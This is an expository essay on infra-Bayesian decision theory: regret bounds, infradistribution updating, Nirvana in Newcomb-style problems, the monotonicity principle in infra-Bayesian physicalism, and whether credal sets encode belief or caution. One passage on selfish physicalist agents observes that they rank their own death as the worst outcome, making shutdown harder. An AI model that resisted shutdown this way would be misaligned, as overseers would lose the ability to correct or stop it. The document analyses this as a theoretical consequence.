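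A Bayesian agent's prior may make messages like these very unlikely unless they are true, so that the agent gives each new promise a probability of 1/2. Suppose that, if the promise is true, playing Y at turn $t$ prevents one bad observation at turn $10t$. Playing Y is then worth it as long as $\gamma^{9t}d/2>c$. With $c=1$ and $d=10$, the agent plays Y for about the first $0.18/(1-\gamma)$ turns, and its regret is about 0.16 however patient it is. If $d$ were less than $2c$, it would never play Y. An infra-Bayesian agent with a similarly contrived prior over laws can make the same mistake.

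### Classes without traps

Some classes are learnable for a very wide range of goals. An infra-bandit is a law that assigns each action a credal set over observations. Each action's set stays the same in every round, though Murphy can pick a different member of it each time.

For example, suppose lever X gives observation 1 with a probability between 17% and 31%, while lever Y is equally likely to give observation 2 or observation 3, but with an otherwise unknown probability. If only observation 1 is bad, with a loss of 1, then the worst-case expected loss is 0.31 for X and 1 for Y. If only observation 2 is bad, with the same loss, then the worst-case expected loss is 0.83 for X and 0.5 for Y. The best lever depends on the loss function, but any class of infra-bandits with finitely many actions and observations is learnable for both of these losses, and for every other bounded loss that depends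 only on the current round's action and observation.

In the proof, the agent tries every action, then mostly plays the one with the lowest average loss so far, while still trying the others less and less often. Let $a^*$ be the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss per round under the true law, and call that loss $v$. Whatever Murphy does, the average loss from playing $a^*$ many times is very unlikely to be much above $v$. If another action's average rises above that of $a^*$, the agent stops favoring it. Since experiments eventually take up a negligible share of the rounds, the agent's overall average loss ends up at most slightly above $v$.

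Murphy can still try to mislead the agent. Suppose X always has a loss of 0.3, while Murphy can give Y any loss up to 0.9. Murphy gives Y a loss of 0 for 100 rounds and 0.9 in every round after that. After 50 of these bad rounds, Y's average loss has risen to 0.3 and the agent is about to switch to X. Over the 150 rounds, the agent's total loss is 45, the same as if it had always chosen X. To make a bad action look good, Murphy must first give the agent low losses, which offset the high losses that follow.

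The agent in this proof tracks only its average loss from each action and never identifies the true law. An agent with a different goal would record different averages and might settle on a different action. So the class is learnable for every loss of this kind, but no single policy learns it for all of them.

Kosoy proved a similar result for infra-POMDPs, which are laws in which the world has a hidden state that changes over time. The current state and the agent's action determine a credal set for the next state, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. An infra-POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that is certain to get it from one to the other whatever Murphy does. Any class of communicating infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable for the same kind of loss. This condition rules out irreversible mistakes whatever the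 loss function is. The tiger environments don't meet it, because no policy can reverse extinction.

But the results need the loss to depend only on the current round. Suppose one of two levers always gives seeds and the other never does, and a bird doesn't know which is which. An ordinary bird needs one round to find out. Now take a bird whose loss in every round is 0 if the first round brought seeds and 1 if it didn't. If this bird starts with the wrong lever, it has a regret of 1 and nothing it does later can help, so its loss function has created a trap that the levers alone don't contain.

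### How the loss enters the regret bounds

Learnability only requires regret to vanish eventually, while regret bounds describe how quickly it vanishes. The loss function (a reward function in most of this work) affects these bounds in several ways.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighborhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and nobody can predict which, but the expected total number of trips is constant. So is the expected number of trips on a road that crosses both routes. A hypothesis consists of values for these two constants, so it describes how many people drive but not how long they wait. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights.

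For hypotheses made of linear constraints like these, Kosoy's algorithm has a total regret over $N$ rounds of at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}+D_Z^2\,C\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space, and $D_W$ is the number of independent constraints in each hypothesis. $R$ measures the size of the hypotheses' parameters. $S$ is smaller when the constraints meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes at a shallower angle. None of these four numbers depends on the reward. $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, and it appears only in a term that doesn't grow with $\sqrt{N}$.

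The theorem also requires the reward to be a convex function of the outcome and to change no faster than the outcome does. If a reward is too steep, one can scale it down, but the regret bound for the original reward then grows by the same factor. If it isn't convex, Kosoy replaces it with a convex function that has the same worst cases. This function may be steeper than the original, and if it is infinitely steep at some points, the theorem gives no bound. Two agents with the same hypotheses but different rewards can therefore have different guarantees.

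Kosoy proves that regret grows only as $\ln N$ for some problems. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts at least as much reward as the true one, but the best action under the false hypothesis is worse than the true best action. If the two hypotheses allow the same expected outcomes for that worse action, the agent may never notice its mistake. The $\ln N$ rate requires that, in all such cases, the expected outcomes allowed by the two hypotheses differ by at least some minimum distance, called the gap. The reward determines which mistakes count, so a class of hypotheses may have a gap for one goal but not for another. Classical bandit theory has a similar condition, in which the gap is the difference in expected reward between the best action and the next best.

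Kosoy reports that laws which only put a lower or upper limit on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. In a related family of problems, where each law restricts the average outcome to one side of a boundary in $D$ dimensions, regret over $N$ rounds must grow at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With $D=21$ the exponent is 0.9, so a thousand times as many rounds may only halve the regret per round.

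Appel and Kosoy study a stricter kind of learnability, in which a single algorithm's total regret over $T$ rounds must be at most proportional to $T^p$, for some $p<1$, on every model in the class. Their test for it compares the cost of a mistake with how easily the agent could detect it. They define a quantity that they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient:

$$\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[V(M)-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

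The agent has a current estimate $\bar M$ of the world and chooses a distribution $p$ over actions $a$. An adversary then chooses models $M$, with weights $\mu$ that add up to at most one. $V(M)$ is the best reward that an agent could guarantee under $M$, and $f^{\bar M}(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under $\bar M$. $D$ measures how far the predictions of $\bar M$ lie outside what $M$ allows. The adversary looks for models under which the agent misses out on a lot of reward but which the agent can hardly distinguish from $\bar M$ using its observations.

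The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the agent's estimates are good enough, but it isn't learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power. Unlike the distance $D$, the quantity that the adversary maximizes depends on the reward. For example, it is always zero when the reward is constant.

The reward even affects the estimates. In the classical case, accurate predictions can't be too optimistic for long. But suppose a true model implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, the reward is in fact always 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the true model, so it is accurate by that standard, but it overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm deals with this by running an imaginary prediction market. Each model has a bettor who makes money if the model is true and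 the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor, the pessimist, makes money whenever the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm chooses predictions that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely.

The pessimist starts with about half the wealth. If the market's prediction stayed 0.1 too high over 10,000 rounds, the pessimist's wealth would grow by about 0.08% per round, and it would own the whole market after roughly 830 rounds. The market has to lower its prediction before then. Two agents with the same models and history but different reward functions can make different predictions, because their pessimists bet on different things.

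For problems with several states, Appel and Kosoy go further and include the reward in the hypotheses. They replace each model with a surrogate that is true whenever the original is. For each state, the surrogate specifies a recommended action and a lower bound on the expected sum of the immediate reward and a score for the next state. Low regret on the surrogate implies low regret on the original, and total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Laws that limit the reward can therefore still be useful when the problem has enough structure.

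A learner doesn't always need the reward to form its estimates. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 algorithm summarizes what it has learned as an ellipsoid, which it enlarges when the average outcome of an action falls too far outside. This step uses only the actions and outcomes. The algorithm then uses the reward to pick the next action. Its regret bound grows polynomially with the reward's range. Two agents with different rewards would usually try different actions, but if they had the same history, they would have the same ellipsoid. Most of the paper's hardness results involve the reward, because they show that finding the best action can be NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis.

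### How much a guarantee lets the agent waste

A regret bound can allow an agent to behave foolishly in a world that is more favorable than the law requires. A critic of the theory illustrated this with the square-free numbers, which are the whole numbers not divisible by any square greater than 1. They begin 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and make up $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%, of all whole numbers.

An agent loses $c$ each time it plays the wrong action, Y, and nothing when it plays the right one, X. It also loses $d$ for each bad observation. In its environment, the observation is bad at every square-free position and good at all others, whatever the agent does. The agent's faulty policy is to play Y as long as the observations match this sequence, and X forever after the first mismatch. In this environment it therefore plays Y forever, at an average loss of $c+0.608d$ per round.

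A classical agent whose hypotheses are all finite-state environments can have this policy and still learn its class, because the sequence is extremely unlikely to continue for long under any of its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the law "every observation at a multiple of 4 or 9 is good", which is true in this environment. The law leaves the other two thirds of the positions to Murphy, so an agent that always plays X has a worst-case loss of $2d/3$. Under the faulty policy, Murphy can make every unconstrained observation bad, for the same loss of $2d/3$, or produce the square-free sequence, for a loss of $c+0.608d$. The policy therefore has positive regret in the long run only if

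$$c>\left(\frac{2}{3}-\frac{6}{\pi^2}\right)d\approx 0.059\,d$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the loss the law allows and the loss the environment imposes. The agent can waste up to this amount per round without breaking the guarantee. In the original example, $c=1$ and $d=10$, so the faulty policy has a regret of about 0.41 and the law rules it out. With $d=20$, the policy has no regret in the long run, and an agent that has learned the law perfectly may keep playing Y forever.

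The agent can reduce the gap by using a more detailed law:

| Positions where the law requires a good observation | Share left to Murphy | Gap per round | Law rules out the faulty policy if $c=1$ and $d$ is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.392d$ | 2.6 |
| Multiples of 4 | 0.750 | $0.142d$ | 7.0 |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 0.667 | $0.059d$ | 17 |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 0.640 | $0.032d$ | 31 |
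| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 0.627 | $0.019d$ | 53 |

For any given $c$ and $d$, some law of this kind is detailed enough, but no single law is detailed enough for every goal. The drawback of more detail is that the law takes longer to repeat. The law about 4 and 9 repeats every 36 positions, while the one that goes up to 49 repeats only every 44,100.

The same critic described an everyday version, in which an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its laws explains this luck. It has now done so much better than its worst case that it can touch the stove and still meet its guarantee. One answer is that sensible learning algorithms choose a plausible hypothesis and follow its best policy, which wouldn't normally involve touching the stove. That seems right, but then the protection comes from the algorithm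 rather than the regret bound.

### Laws about the agent's own losses

The agent could try to close the gap with laws such as "the observations give me an average loss of at most $k$ per round", one for each of many values of $k$. In the square-free environment, a law with $k=0.608d$ would allow no extra loss, and it would rule out the faulty policy for any positive $c$.

Laws like these put the goal into the hypothesis. The law about multiples of 4 and 9 describes the observations, so an agent that liked the bad observations could use it too. But a limit on "my" average loss is a different constraint for each agent, and an agent whose goal changed would have to replace it.

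The critic objects that there is no good way to choose the averaging period. If the limit applies to the expected loss in each round, the square-free environment violates it for any $k$ below $d$, because a bad observation is certain at every square-free position. The law could instead require at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds, but an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations would eventually violate any such law, however long its period.

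A limit on the average over an infinite future doesn't work either. Any finite record is compatible with it, because enough good observations could still come later. Murphy can keep postponing them. Since a credal set has to include its boundary, it must also contain the case in which they never come, so the law permits everything.

The remaining possibility is to limit the discounted average over the agent's whole life, but then the law has to depend on $\gamma$. Learnability is about how regret on a fixed law behaves as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and a law that depends on $\gamma$ changes along with it. Suppose a stove burns the agent the first $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ times it touches it, and after that turns things to gold. Let a burn have a loss of 1, a round without touching the stove 1/2, and a round with gold 0. Testing this law from the start takes up about 39% of the agent's discounted life,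 however patient it is. If the stove in fact only ever burns, the test causes a regret of about 0.2. If the law is true, never touching the stove causes a regret of about 0.1. Starting the test later reduces the first regret but increases the second. If the gold came after 10,000 touches instead, a patient enough agent could run the test with almost no regret.

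## Utilities inside beliefs, and limits that beliefs place on utilities

Ellsberg's urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and says whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 for a correct bet. If it is yellow, the agent makes no bet and receives a payment $y$ that it knew about from the start. We count winnings instead of losses here, so Murphy picks the distribution with the lowest expected winnings.

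The agent can work out its best plan before the draw. Suppose a plan pays $r$ if the ball is red, $k$ if it is black and $y$ if it is yellow. Murphy gives all 60 uncertain balls whichever color pays less, so the worst-case expected winnings are

$$\tfrac13\,r+\tfrac23\min(k,y)$$

Betting on red guarantees 1/3 whatever $y$ is, and betting on black guarantees $2y/3$, so the agent switches from red to black as $y$ rises past $1/2$. As with Ellsberg's original bets, it chooses red if a yellow ball pays 0 and black if it pays 1.

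The payment for a yellow ball therefore determines the bet, even though the agent bets only when it knows that the ball isn't yellow.

### Updating each distribution separately

Bayesians learn by conditionalization, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls it, and the obvious extension to a credal set is to condition every distribution in it on the evidence. Let $b$ be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. After the agent hears "not yellow", the probability of red is

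$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+b}$$

which lies between 1/3 and 1. The probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. A bet on red now has a worst case of 1/3 and a bet on black a worst case of 0, so the agent bets on red, whatever a yellow ball would have paid.

If $y=1$, this contradicts the agent's own plan and halves its guarantee, from 2/3 to 1/3. Decision theorists call such an agent dynamically inconsistent. The agent does better with some urns, because betting on red gives it an overall chance of winning of $1-b$, which is more than 2/3 if fewer than 30 balls are black. But it gives up a guarantee it wanted, and if it foresaw this, it would pay someone to hold it to the plan.

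The conflict can also arise when a yellow ball pays nothing. Suppose that after hearing "not yellow", the agent can take a sure payment of 0.5 instead of betting. If it has conditioned each distribution separately, it takes the money, because the probability of red might be only 1/3. Yet a plan to bet on red is worth 1/3, while a plan to take the money is worth only 1/6, because in the worst case all 60 balls are yellow and the agent gets the offer only a third of the time.

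A Bayesian never has this problem. Under a single distribution, the yellow balls add the same amount to every plan's expected utility. Conditioning subtracts that amount and divides the rest by the probability of "not yellow", and neither step changes the ranking of the plans. In a credal set, the amount and the probability both vary between distributions, and both affect which distribution is the worst.

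### A measure and a constant

To update without contradicting the plan, Kosoy and Appel replace each distribution with a pair. The first part is a measure, which gives weights to outcomes as a probability distribution does, except that the weights need not add up to one. The second part is a constant in units of utility. A general infradistribution is a closed, convex set of such pairs that meets some further technical conditions. The worst-case expected value of a utility function $u$ is

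$$\min_{(m,c)}\Big[\sum_s m(s)\,u(s)+c\Big]$$

A credal set is the special case in which every measure is a probability distribution and every constant is zero.

When the agent learns that an event $E$ has happened, each pair changes as follows:

$$(m,\,c)\;\longmapsto\;\Big(m\text{ restricted to }E,\;\;c+\sum_{s\notin E}m(s)\,u(s)\Big)$$

The agent adds up the utility that outcomes outside $E$ would have contributed, moves it into the constant, and then removes those outcomes' weights. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the constant represents expected utility in the counterfactual branches, while the scale of the measure represents how probable the present branch was.

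For the urn, each possible $b$ gives one pair. After "not yellow", its measure puts 1/3 on red and $b$ on black, and its constant is $y(2/3-b)$:

| Yellow pays | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | Worst case of betting on red | Worst case of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | $b$ | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | $b$ | $2/3-b$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst cases are the same as those of the original plans, so the agent now does what it planned. In the second row, a higher $b$ raises the chance that a bet on black wins but lowers the constant by the same amount, so Murphy can't gain anything by changing $b$.

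We can rescale each row, without changing the ranking of bets, so that a bet paying 0 on both colors is worth 0 and a bet paying 1 on both is worth 1. For payoffs $r$ and $k$ between 0 and 1, the worst case is then $r$ if yellow pays 0, and $(r+2k)/3$ if yellow pays 1. Although both agents started with the same credal set and heard the same news, the first acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the ball is red, and the second acts like one who gives black a probability of 2/3.

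Kosoy told Filan that an equivalent update rule was already in the literature. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed it in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), but they stated it in terms of preferences between policies, without the pairs that Kosoy and Appel later added.

This settles the updating test for infra-Bayesian agents. If the conservation group and the logging company have the same law and read the same report, they can still end up with different infradistributions. Their measures will be the same before rescaling, but their constants can differ, because each constant depends on what the agent would have done if the report had been different, and on how much it cares about what would have happened then. For example, if a yellow ball would have led to a game worth 1 to a good player and 0 to a bad one, the agent would need to know how well it would have played before it could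 bet on red or black.

Kosoy prefers to describe an infradistribution as a rule that gives a value to every utility function. A probability distribution is a linear rule, while an infradistribution only has to be monotone (better payoffs never get a lower value) and concave (an average of two utility functions gets at least the average of their values). Under this description, the agent's updated belief still applies to any payoffs on red and black, and only the payoff on yellow is already built into it.

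The result is hard to see as a belief about the ball. An agent that gets nothing for yellow would turn down a sure payment of 0.99 to bet on red, as if it had learned that the ball is red, although the urn may have held twice as many black balls as red ones. The bet makes sense as part of a plan whose worst case is an urn with no black balls, because in that urn the bet always wins.

### An agent that never updates

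One can reply that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need this update, because it can fix its whole policy in advance using only the original credal set, which doesn't include the payoff for a yellow ball. The utilities then stay in the loss function, and when the evidence comes in, the agent looks up what to do. The constant is a stored result that anyone could recompute from the original set, the evidence and the agent's goal.

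The reply is correct, so updating doesn't force utilities into the hypotheses an agent starts with. But the infra-Bayesian still lacks a summary of the evidence that works for any goal, which a Bayesian has. A Bayesian can forget the prior and the history, keep only the updated distribution, and use it even if the goal changes later. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent that gets 1 for yellow passes its updated infradistribution to a friend who gets nothing for yellow. If she uses it, she bets on black, and her plan's worst case is 0 when it could have been 1/3. To advise her properly, the agent has to give her the original credal set and tell her that the ball isn't yellow.

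With this urn, the agent could store the probability of yellow under each distribution, $2/3-b$, and multiply by the payment later. That would keep the goal out of the stored belief but require storing one extra number. After a long history, though, things could have gone differently in a great many ways, and storing the probability of each amounts to keeping the original distributions.

Fixing a policy in advance also takes a lot of computation. An agent that sees one bit per round and acts for 20 rounds has to choose an action for each of 1,048,575 possible sequences of past bits. For 100 rounds, the number is about $10^{30}$. An agent that can't compute all these choices in advance has to work out its actions as it goes. To follow the plan it would have made, it must consider the branches that didn't happen, and their value depends on its goal.

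### Nirvana

Utilities also enter infra-Bayesian hypotheses through problems in which something predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega offers the agent two boxes, and the agent can take either the first box or both. The first box holds \$1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second box always holds \$1,000.

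An environment can't make the contents of a box depend on an action the agent hasn't taken yet. The hypothesis can instead leave the prediction to Murphy, but then Murphy predicts "both" whatever the agent does. Taking one box has a worst case of \$0 and taking both has a worst case of \$1,000, so the agent takes both and gets \$1,000.

Kosoy and Appel solve this by adding an imaginary outcome to the hypothesis. If the agent's action shows that the prediction was false, the agent goes to a state of infinite utility, which they call Nirvana:

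| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | \$1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Agent takes both | Nirvana | \$1,000 |

Murphy never picks Nirvana, so the predictions are always correct in the worst case. Taking one box now has a worst case of \$1 million, so the agent takes one box. The agent will never see evidence against Nirvana, because Omega really is a good predictor and the agent never catches it in a mistake.

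Counterfactual mugging, another of Omega's games, needs both Nirvana and the constant. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for \$100. On tails, Omega pays the agent \$1 million, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. After the coin lands heads, the agent has one pair for each prediction, and both measures have a weight of 1/2. The constant is \$500,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would pay and \$0 if it predicted a refusal.

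If the agent pays, a predicted refusal leads to Nirvana, so Murphy has to use the prediction that the agent pays, and the result is \$500,000 − \$50 = \$499,950. If the agent refuses, Murphy uses the predicted refusal, and the result is \$0, so the agent pays. A Bayesian who has updated on heads sees only a choice between losing \$100 and losing nothing, and refuses.

Nirvana works only if a false prediction has some chance of being exposed. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the first box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Murphy can leave the box empty by predicting that the agent would take both. The agent then never sees a full box and can't prove the prediction wrong. Kosoy told Filan that Nirvana needs a condition called pseudocausality, which says that the agent's choices in a situation of probability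 zero can't affect what happens. Nirvana does work if the prediction is instead about what the agent does on seeing an empty box. If the agent would take only the empty box, Omega can't show it one, because doing so would falsify the prediction.

Nirvana is the same for every agent, even though it looks like a goal inside a hypothesis. The hypothesis specifies only that the outcome is better than anything on the agent's scale, whatever that scale measures, so two agents with opposite goals could both use it. Kosoy and Appel also found a way to write the hypothesis without any reward, by assigning an empty set of distributions to what follows a false prediction. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so Murphy still avoids the false prediction, but the hypothesis now simply treats such a history as impossible.

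The fifth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* handles these problems using contributions, which are measures whose total weight is at most one. Since the agent now counts losses, Murphy tries to maximize expected loss, and missing probability adds nothing to it. Removing all the weight after a false prediction therefore has the same effect as Nirvana, provided no outcome has a negative loss.

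Suppose the loss in Newcomb's problem is the amount by which the agent falls short of \$1,001,000. With a correct prediction, the loss is 1,000 for taking one box and 1,000,000 for taking both. A false prediction gives 0, so Murphy predicts correctly and the agent takes one box. Now subtract 1,001,000 from every loss. This would make no difference to an agent with ordinary credal sets, but here a correct prediction gives −1,000,000 or −1,000, while a false one still gives 0, which is now the worst result. Murphy therefore always predicts falsely, and the agent no longer cares which boxes it takes. Hypotheses of this kind thus depend on where zero lies on the agent's loss scale, even though they don't depend on what the agent wants.

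### Computations that might be running

In the urn example, a goal affected the agent's beliefs. The form of an agent's beliefs can also restrict its goals, as in a version of the theory that Kosoy and Appel presented in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021).

Ordinary laws describe the world in terms of the agent's actions and observations. The laws of physics don't, so an ordinary agent has to add rules that translate physics into observations, such as the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel point out that such an agent will take some strange hypotheses seriously. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black, which is a very simple event from the agent's point of view. A hypothesis in which the constants of nature change at that moment is therefore only slightly more complex than one in which they stay the same.

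A physicalist hypothesis is instead a joint belief about the state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. The agent is one of these programs, and it locates itself by asking whether the universe runs its source code and with which inputs. Its loss depends only on which computations the universe runs and on their outputs. A selfish agent cares about the inputs its own code receives, and an agent that wants diamonds cares about computations that simulate a world with diamonds.

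The agent judges whether the universe runs a program by comparing what the universe would look like for each possible output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. If the output is 0, a lamp is on with probability 0.9, and if the output is 1, the lamp is on with probability 0.3. These distributions differ by 0.6 and overlap by 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is at most the overlap, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, the agent would have no evidence that the program was running.

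However, the probability that a program is running has no upper limit below 1. The agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy explained to Filan that any description of the universe might leave out finer detail, which might involve more computations. Even a complete description in terms of quantum fields could omit something smaller that encodes suffering people. If a hypothesis could rule out such computations, a more detailed description might contradict the hypothesis instead of making it more precise.

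This limits what the agent can want. Let $\alpha$ be the set of all the ways that programs' outputs could turn out, given the physical facts. The more computations the universe runs, the more outputs the facts determine, and the smaller $\alpha$ is. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that if a hypothesis allows some $\alpha$, it also allows any smaller set that still contains the true outputs. Murphy can therefore always add computations but can't always remove them. As a result, a loss function $L$ has the same worst case, under every hypothesis, as the function

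$$L^{\max}(\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha}L(\alpha')$$

where each $\alpha'$ also has to contain the true outputs. $L^{\max}$ is monotone: it never rises when more computations run. Kosoy and Appel call the requirement that a loss function have this property the monotonicity principle.

Suppose the agent can bring about either the universe in the lamp example or one in which the program certainly runs. If the agent wants the program to run, with a loss of 1 if it doesn't, the worst-case loss is 0.4 in the first universe and 0 in the second, so the agent chooses the second. If it wants the program not to run, with a loss of 1 if it does, the worst-case loss is 1 in both, so the agent is indifferent between them.

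Kosoy's own example, in a comment, is an agent whose only possible experiences are of being in a red room and being in a green room. We add some losses for an agent that hates the red room:

| Experiences that occur | Loss the agent was given | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red room only | 1 | 1 |
| Green room only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last column gives the highest loss Murphy can reach by adding experiences. The agent will try to get into the green room, but it won't do anything to avoid the red one. Different goals are equivalent here for every hypothesis, whereas in the parcel example different hypotheses were equivalent for one goal.

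Two physicalist agents also can't have exactly opposite goals about which computations should run. If neither a loss function $L$ nor its negative $-L$ ever rises when more computations run, then $L$ doesn't depend on which computations run. One can still write down any loss function and combine it with any belief, as in the Bayesian case, but if the loss function isn't monotone in this way, the agent acts on a different one.

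### Goals worse than nothing

For a physicalist agent, the destruction of everything it cares about is always the worst outcome, and creating another, causally separate world can never make things worse. If the agent is selfish, nothing is worse than its own death. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. The loss function they construct for selfish agents counts only the copy with the lowest loss, so if one copy has a loss of 0.2 and another 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.2. If a copy dies early, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation of its life.

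Some other goals are impossible because the loss function refers only to computations. The agent can't prefer a real forest to a perfect simulation of one, or care whether the universe runs its code once or 80 times with the same input. Kosoy regards this as a philosophical position that people can find objectionable or liberating. Unlike monotonicity, this limit doesn't come from Murphy's freedom to add computations.

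A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the destruction of the universe. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know", and offered several possible explanations. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also lists them, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that people aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so, and it took humanity centuries to stop treating human minds as a special part of nature. If that is right, the theory may describe some ideal agents, but describing human goals requires another theory.

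Another possibility is that something is wrong with the formalism. A third is that an agent can never be certain what death is like, because it has never died before. Suppose being dead has a loss of 1, but the agent gives a 10% chance to an afterlife with a loss of 0. Dying then has an expected loss of 0.9, so the agent will prefer it to a life with a loss of 0.95. Kosoy and Appel suggest that we could reinterpret a preference for death over a terrible life as a prior biased against believing in death.

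This turns a goal into a belief, much as we could trade utility for probability in the two conservation groups. It can reproduce the person's choices, but it seems to attribute a belief to many people who make those choices that they don't hold. For example, someone may be sure that there is no afterlife and still prefer death to torture.

The last possibility is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. About a year after the post appeared, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. But the theory remained Kosoy's best guess about how an agent that is part of the universe should reason.

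The restriction is less severe than it first seems, because a goal can be about a whole history. The agent can't want the universe not to run a program that simulates a suffering person, but it can want the universe to run a program that simulates a society in which nobody suffers. If there is only one society, the agent achieves this by preventing suffering. Kosoy and Appel therefore expect an AI that adopted the monotone version of a person's goal to do nearly what the person wanted in most cases. The AI might choose wrongly if the only alternative to destroying everything was something even worse, or if it created several separate worlds and some of them were bad. They add that they may have overlooked other failures.

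In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the restriction by changing how the agent infers which computations are running. The new method takes the possibilities that the old one allows, keeps only those in which no more computations run than the physical evidence requires, and then adds back only what is needed to make the result a valid hypothesis. In the lamp example, the program now runs with probability at most 0.6. An agent that dislikes the program has a worst-case loss of 0.6 in that universe and 1 in the universe where the program certainly runs, so it now chooses the first. The monotonicity principle is therefore a feature of the 2021 theory and not of infra-Bayesianism in general.

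Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 but were reluctant to make it. They thought that adding detail to a description of the universe should narrow down what it allows, and they expected an agent without this property to have trouble learning. If a coarse description implies that a program isn't running, and a finer one shows that it is, the agent has to give up the first description instead of adding to it.

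## Whether a credal set records belief or caution

A gambler knows that a ten-sided die is fair, but is so nervous that he values every bet on it at the average of its two worst results. A bet that pays the number rolled is worth 1.5 to him, although its average payoff is 5.5. An infra-Bayesian would also value this bet at 1.5 if its credal set contained every distribution that gives no face a probability above 1/2, because Murphy would put 1/2 on each of the two worst faces. The gambler and the infra-Bayesian would also agree on the value of every other bet on the die. The gambler has no doubts about the die, so in his case the set represents only his caution. *Decision-making under risk* (2023) points out that worst-case expected utility, with its sign reversed, is a coherent risk measure, a standard way to quantify financial risk.

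Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, raised this problem in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He didn't see anything that forced the theory to use worst-case reasoning. He wrote that risk aversion was the obvious justification, but that people's risk aversion is quite different from assuming the worst, and none of the theory's results seemed to depend on it.

Shah also posted this opinion under the first infra-Bayesian post, where Kosoy replied that worst-case choice is meant to secure a guarantee. Kosoy added that such choice may not be so far from risk aversion, since an infradistribution is equivalent to a concave rule for valuing payoffs. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy had called concavity "a way of making risk-averse decisions".

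This second point worried Shah, who thought that a belief should "reflect reality". A belief may be unable to do that if it also has to express the agent's aversion to risk. In his example, another agent produces half the bits in a sequence. You can't model this agent, but you suspect it slightly favors 1. A risk-averse person might make a small bet on 1, while someone with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them.

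According to a reply, an agent with a credal set and utility linear in money bets either everything or nothing, because its worst-case gain is proportional to its stake. More general infradistributions allow small bets. Suppose an agent has 50 cents, can bet at even odds on the value of a bit, and values any plan at the lower of its payoff if the bit is 1 and three times its payoff if the bit is 0. If it bets $x$ dollars on 1, these numbers are $0.5+x$ and $3(0.5-x)$. The best bet is 25 cents, which makes both equal to 0.75.

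Shah answered that this looked like finding a set to rationalize the behavior, when the facts should determine the set. The reply was that a credal set represents the factual claim that it contains the true distribution, while a more general infradistribution is like a fuzzy property, which distributions can have to different degrees. In the betting example, if the bit is 0 with probability $q$, the degree is $1-2q/3$. The agent's guarantee is 75 cents times this degree, so it ranges from 75 cents if the bit is certainly 1 to 25 cents if it is certainly 0.

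Economists use the same formula. In a model by Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro, the agent divides its expected utility under each distribution by the distribution's degree of membership in a fuzzy set, then uses the lowest result. In another model, the agent instead adds a constant to each expected utility, much as infradistributions do. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, reports that both the degrees and the constants vary with an agent's aversion to uncertainty, so neither reflects belief alone. Shah's worry therefore applies most strongly to general infradistributions.

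### What the guarantee settles

Kosoy's argument from guarantees explains why an agent should judge a bet by its worst case rather than its best. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls, and the probability of drawing black is between 0.3 and 0.7. A worst-case agent will pay at most 0.30 for a bet that pays 1 on black, so it won't lose money on average wherever the true probability lies in that range. A best-case agent will pay up to 0.70 and may lose as much as 0.40 on average.

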